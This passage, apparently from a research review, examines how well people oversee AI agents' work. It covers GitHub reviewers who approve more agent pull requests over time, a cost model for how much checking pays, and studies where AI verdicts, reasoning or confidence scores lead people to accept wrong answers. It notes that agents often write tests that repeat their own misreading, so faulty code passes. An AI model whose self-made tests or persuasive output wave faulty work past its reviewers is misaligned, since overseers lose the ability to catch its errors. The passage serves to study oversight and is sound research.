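| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary log. With the new display, participants found errors faster but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. Participants could also use the browser themselves, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference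 between the displays.

### Developers at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents for professional work, 12 of them at the company that employs the researchers. The developers did much of their supervision before there was anything to inspect, by restricting what the agent could do, planning the work with it and watching it as it ran. They also reviewed the finished code. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did the same, but the silent defects in that study passed the tests. The interviews don't show how often relying on tests in this way misleads developers at work.

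On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a *pull request* is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

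This pattern could reflect complacency or better code, since reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. All four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues argue against better code as the explanation because approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. They also found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. Neither finding is conclusive, since experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The median time to receive a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than slower reading.

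Other records suggest the opposite. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of messages about AI-generated code than about human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code had more faults. The research surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does take place.

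### How much checking pays

Reviewers who check less as an agent improves are not necessarily careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and someone who searches steadily needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. After *V* minutes of searching, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). Repairing a found error takes *R* minutes, and a missed one takes up *c* minutes later.

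Each minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the one before. Checking is worth continuing until the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error falls to κ/(*c* − *R*). If finding an error takes five minutes on average (κ), repairing it takes ten (*R*) and missing it wastes ten hours (*c*), this threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If *q*, the chance of an error before checking, is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/0.0085) minutes. Otherwise it is zero.

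A reviewer who follows the formula therefore works faster with a better agent but lets errors through in the same share of drafts, 0.85%, whether the agent errs in 30% of them or 3%. Quality improves only once the agent's error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking.

The formula also puts a price on trusting an agent too much. Say that the agent errs in 10% of drafts:

| What the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking per draft | Errors missed per 100 drafts |
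|---|---|---|
| The agent errs in 10% of drafts | 12.3 | 0.85 |
| The agent errs in 1% of drafts | 0.8 | 8.5 |

The second reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the time not spent on repairs. The additional errors later take up an average of 46 minutes per draft, often of someone else's time, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. A short run of good work is weak evidence for such trust. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, 20 faultless drafts in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 14%. Showing that it is below 0.85% would take 352 in a row.

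Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, not people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs that a smaller Claude model had drafted, and it could look up each of the nine figures in the companies' filings. The prompt counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In the main test, 30% of briefs contained one. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in all 40 briefs and missed no errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure got through in nine. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified but still made no lookups.

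Since 3% is below the break-even point, skipping the check was the correct choice given the numbers in the prompt. The reviewer acted sensibly on false information, and Lijo writes that the result is not direct evidence about people. The formula also treats every minute of searching as equally effective, which was not true of people in the robot experiment. Those who worked with the robot spent as long on the boards as people working alone but found less.

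### When a second AI has already judged the work

The closest match to the robot experiment would compare people who judge AI output after another AI has judged it with people who judge it alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They recruited people online to decide whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

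The fact-checker was much weaker on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better. The researchers therefore tested how to present its work on these sentences. They divided people into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, with warnings that it could mislead them. These are some of the effects on accuracy, compared with the group that worked alone:

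| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79% against 71%) | No clear effect (64% against 62%) |
| The verdict | Better | Slightly worse, not significant |
| The verdict and a confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and the verdict | Better | Worse |
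| Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Wrong AI verdicts did the clearest harm when they came with reasoning or a confidence score. Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The best arrangement overall let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and settled the rest by a majority vote of several people who saw the evidence. It reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

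In a later round, raters from the same pool had improved with practice and were right 82.7% of the time unaided on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them, and the complete output, with verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate than people working alone. Perhaps they had less to gain from a correct verdict but still followed some of the wrong ones.

Unlike *Looks Fine to Me*, this experiment has a solo condition, and it finds a loss compared with working alone. But the fact-checker was wrong about 40% of the sentences in question, while the robot missed about 5% of the defects, so these raters had far more reason to be sceptical. The results also concern people's answers, not how hard they looked. Someone could have searched thoroughly and still been convinced by a wrong argument, much as radiologists in Milan gave up correct ratings to match an AI.

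Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, come closer to measuring the search. They planted defects in small programs and had 29 developers review them, either unaided or starting from a review by ChatGPT. The programs were not written by an AI agent. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as unaided developers. If they had also found half of the remaining defects, they would have reached about 71%. That is probably too much to expect, since some defects are hard for everyone, but they added very little. They commented mostly on the lines that ChatGPT's reviews had flagged. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. Starting from ChatGPT's review did not save time either.

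Studies of other kinds of AI answers also found that a persuasive case for a wrong answer does harm. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. AI explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones, and passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical cases with and without AI advice. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted 92% of the wrong advice that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice that had one. Sources seem harmless when people draw their own conclusions from them, as the DeepMind raters did, but risky when they support a conclusion the AI has already given.

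### Inspection and agent review, feature by feature

Agent review differs from the inspection experiments in ways that could enlarge or reduce the loss, meaning the share of defects that a person misses only because a machine has already done its part:

| Feature | Inspection experiments | Review of an agent's work | The loss should |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common defects are | Often rare, once a good robot has marked its finds | Common in hard tasks, rare in routine ones | Grow as agents improve |
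| Prior knowledge of defect types | Good, usually a handful of types | Mostly poor | Probably grow |
| Cost of a full check | Mostly seconds | Minutes to hours | Grow |
| Local marks or overall verdict | Mostly local marks | Mostly a verdict, such as "tests passed" | Uncertain |
| Shared blind spots | The robot did not make the boards | The agent often makes both the work and the tests | Uncertain, but each lapse costs more |
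| Expertise | Students and some professionals | Beginners to specialists | Uncertain |
| Stakes | Low in the laboratory | Trivial to severe | Probably shrink where an error would clearly matter |
| Session length | Often an hour or two | Up to months | Probably grow |

The people working with the robot inspected 240 circuit boards without encountering a defect it had failed to mark. The rarity of such defects is one rival explanation for why they then missed so many. Routine agent work can be just as free of errors. Lijo's smaller model made no mistakes in 140 briefs, so Lijo had to plant errors. If rarity caused people to miss the defects, reviewers will also miss a growing share of an agent's errors as those errors become rarer, though the total number they miss may still fall.

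Reviewers also rarely know what kind of defect to look for. An inspector whose attention drifts can still check the board for cracks, but a reviewer has to work out which requirements the agent could have got wrong, and a passing test makes it easy to skip that step. People also don't always agree on what counts as a failure. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that, of 30 agent runs human annotators had marked as successful, eight were judged failures on re-examination. There is little evidence that agents make the problem worse, because reviewers of a colleague's code overlook requirements too.

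Fully checking an AI agent's work takes far longer than inspecting a circuit board, which took people between 11 and 19 seconds. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, according to Lijo. In Lijo's formula, slower checking makes it worthwhile to stop sooner, so even a careful reviewer lets more errors through. Some of those missed errors are therefore a reasonable trade for the time saved. But reviewers are also more tempted to cut a check short when doing so saves an hour rather than ten seconds.

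The effect of replacing local marks with an overall verdict is harder to predict. A mark on an X-ray draws the eye to one place and "tests passed" doesn't, so people who still search after a verdict should search more evenly. In baggage screening, people who got only a general message did keep searching for themselves, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often made only general checks. Developers who got comments on particular lines stayed close to those lines, and finer marks don't always help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people checked an AI's answers less when the answers came with signs of how uncertain the relations between facts were. Signs of uncertainty about single words or the whole answer made no significant difference.

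An agent that misreads a request is likely to write tests that repeat the misreading, and its code will pass them. Adding a second AI doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the same model and other models reviewed AI-written material with planted errors, and even their combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the errors. That leaves the rest for the human reviewer to find, a much larger share than the robot missed. This doesn't tell us whether people will look less carefully, but more errors will get through if they do. People can also pick up a machine's mistakes, like the volunteers who kept making a biased AI's errors after they no longer had its help.

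Expertise should help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so the gains probably came from knowing how to program. The Siemens workers, who knew their boards, also overruled nearly all of the AI's wrong verdicts when they had heatmaps. But practice did not protect the DeepMind raters from wrong verdicts, and veteran radiologists missed many cancers that the AI had not marked. Agents also let people take on work they could not have done themselves. One participant accepted code knowing what it should produce but not how all of it worked.

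People say that they check more when a mistake would matter. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant reported being more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a greater impact or if the answer seemed illogical. One of the programmers said the laboratory tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the loss for important work. But these are self-reports, and nurses on real wards, who had strong reasons to be careful, carried out an independent double check in only 1% of cases. High stakes may help only when the person also believes that the particular item could be wrong.

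The circuit-board session lasted about 90 minutes, whereas a developer may review the same agent's work for months. The rise in approvals on GitHub could reflect a slow decline in care, but it could also reflect better code. In the experiment with the space capsule's diagnostic aid, 20 correct diagnoses made people no more careless than five, but 20 is few compared with a year's pull requests. Much depends on whether reviewers find out that they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance to the accuracy of the AI adviser. Without timely feedback, people may keep relying on an adviser that is always wrong. A developer might not learn that approved code was faulty until a customer complains weeks later, and might never connect the fault with the review.
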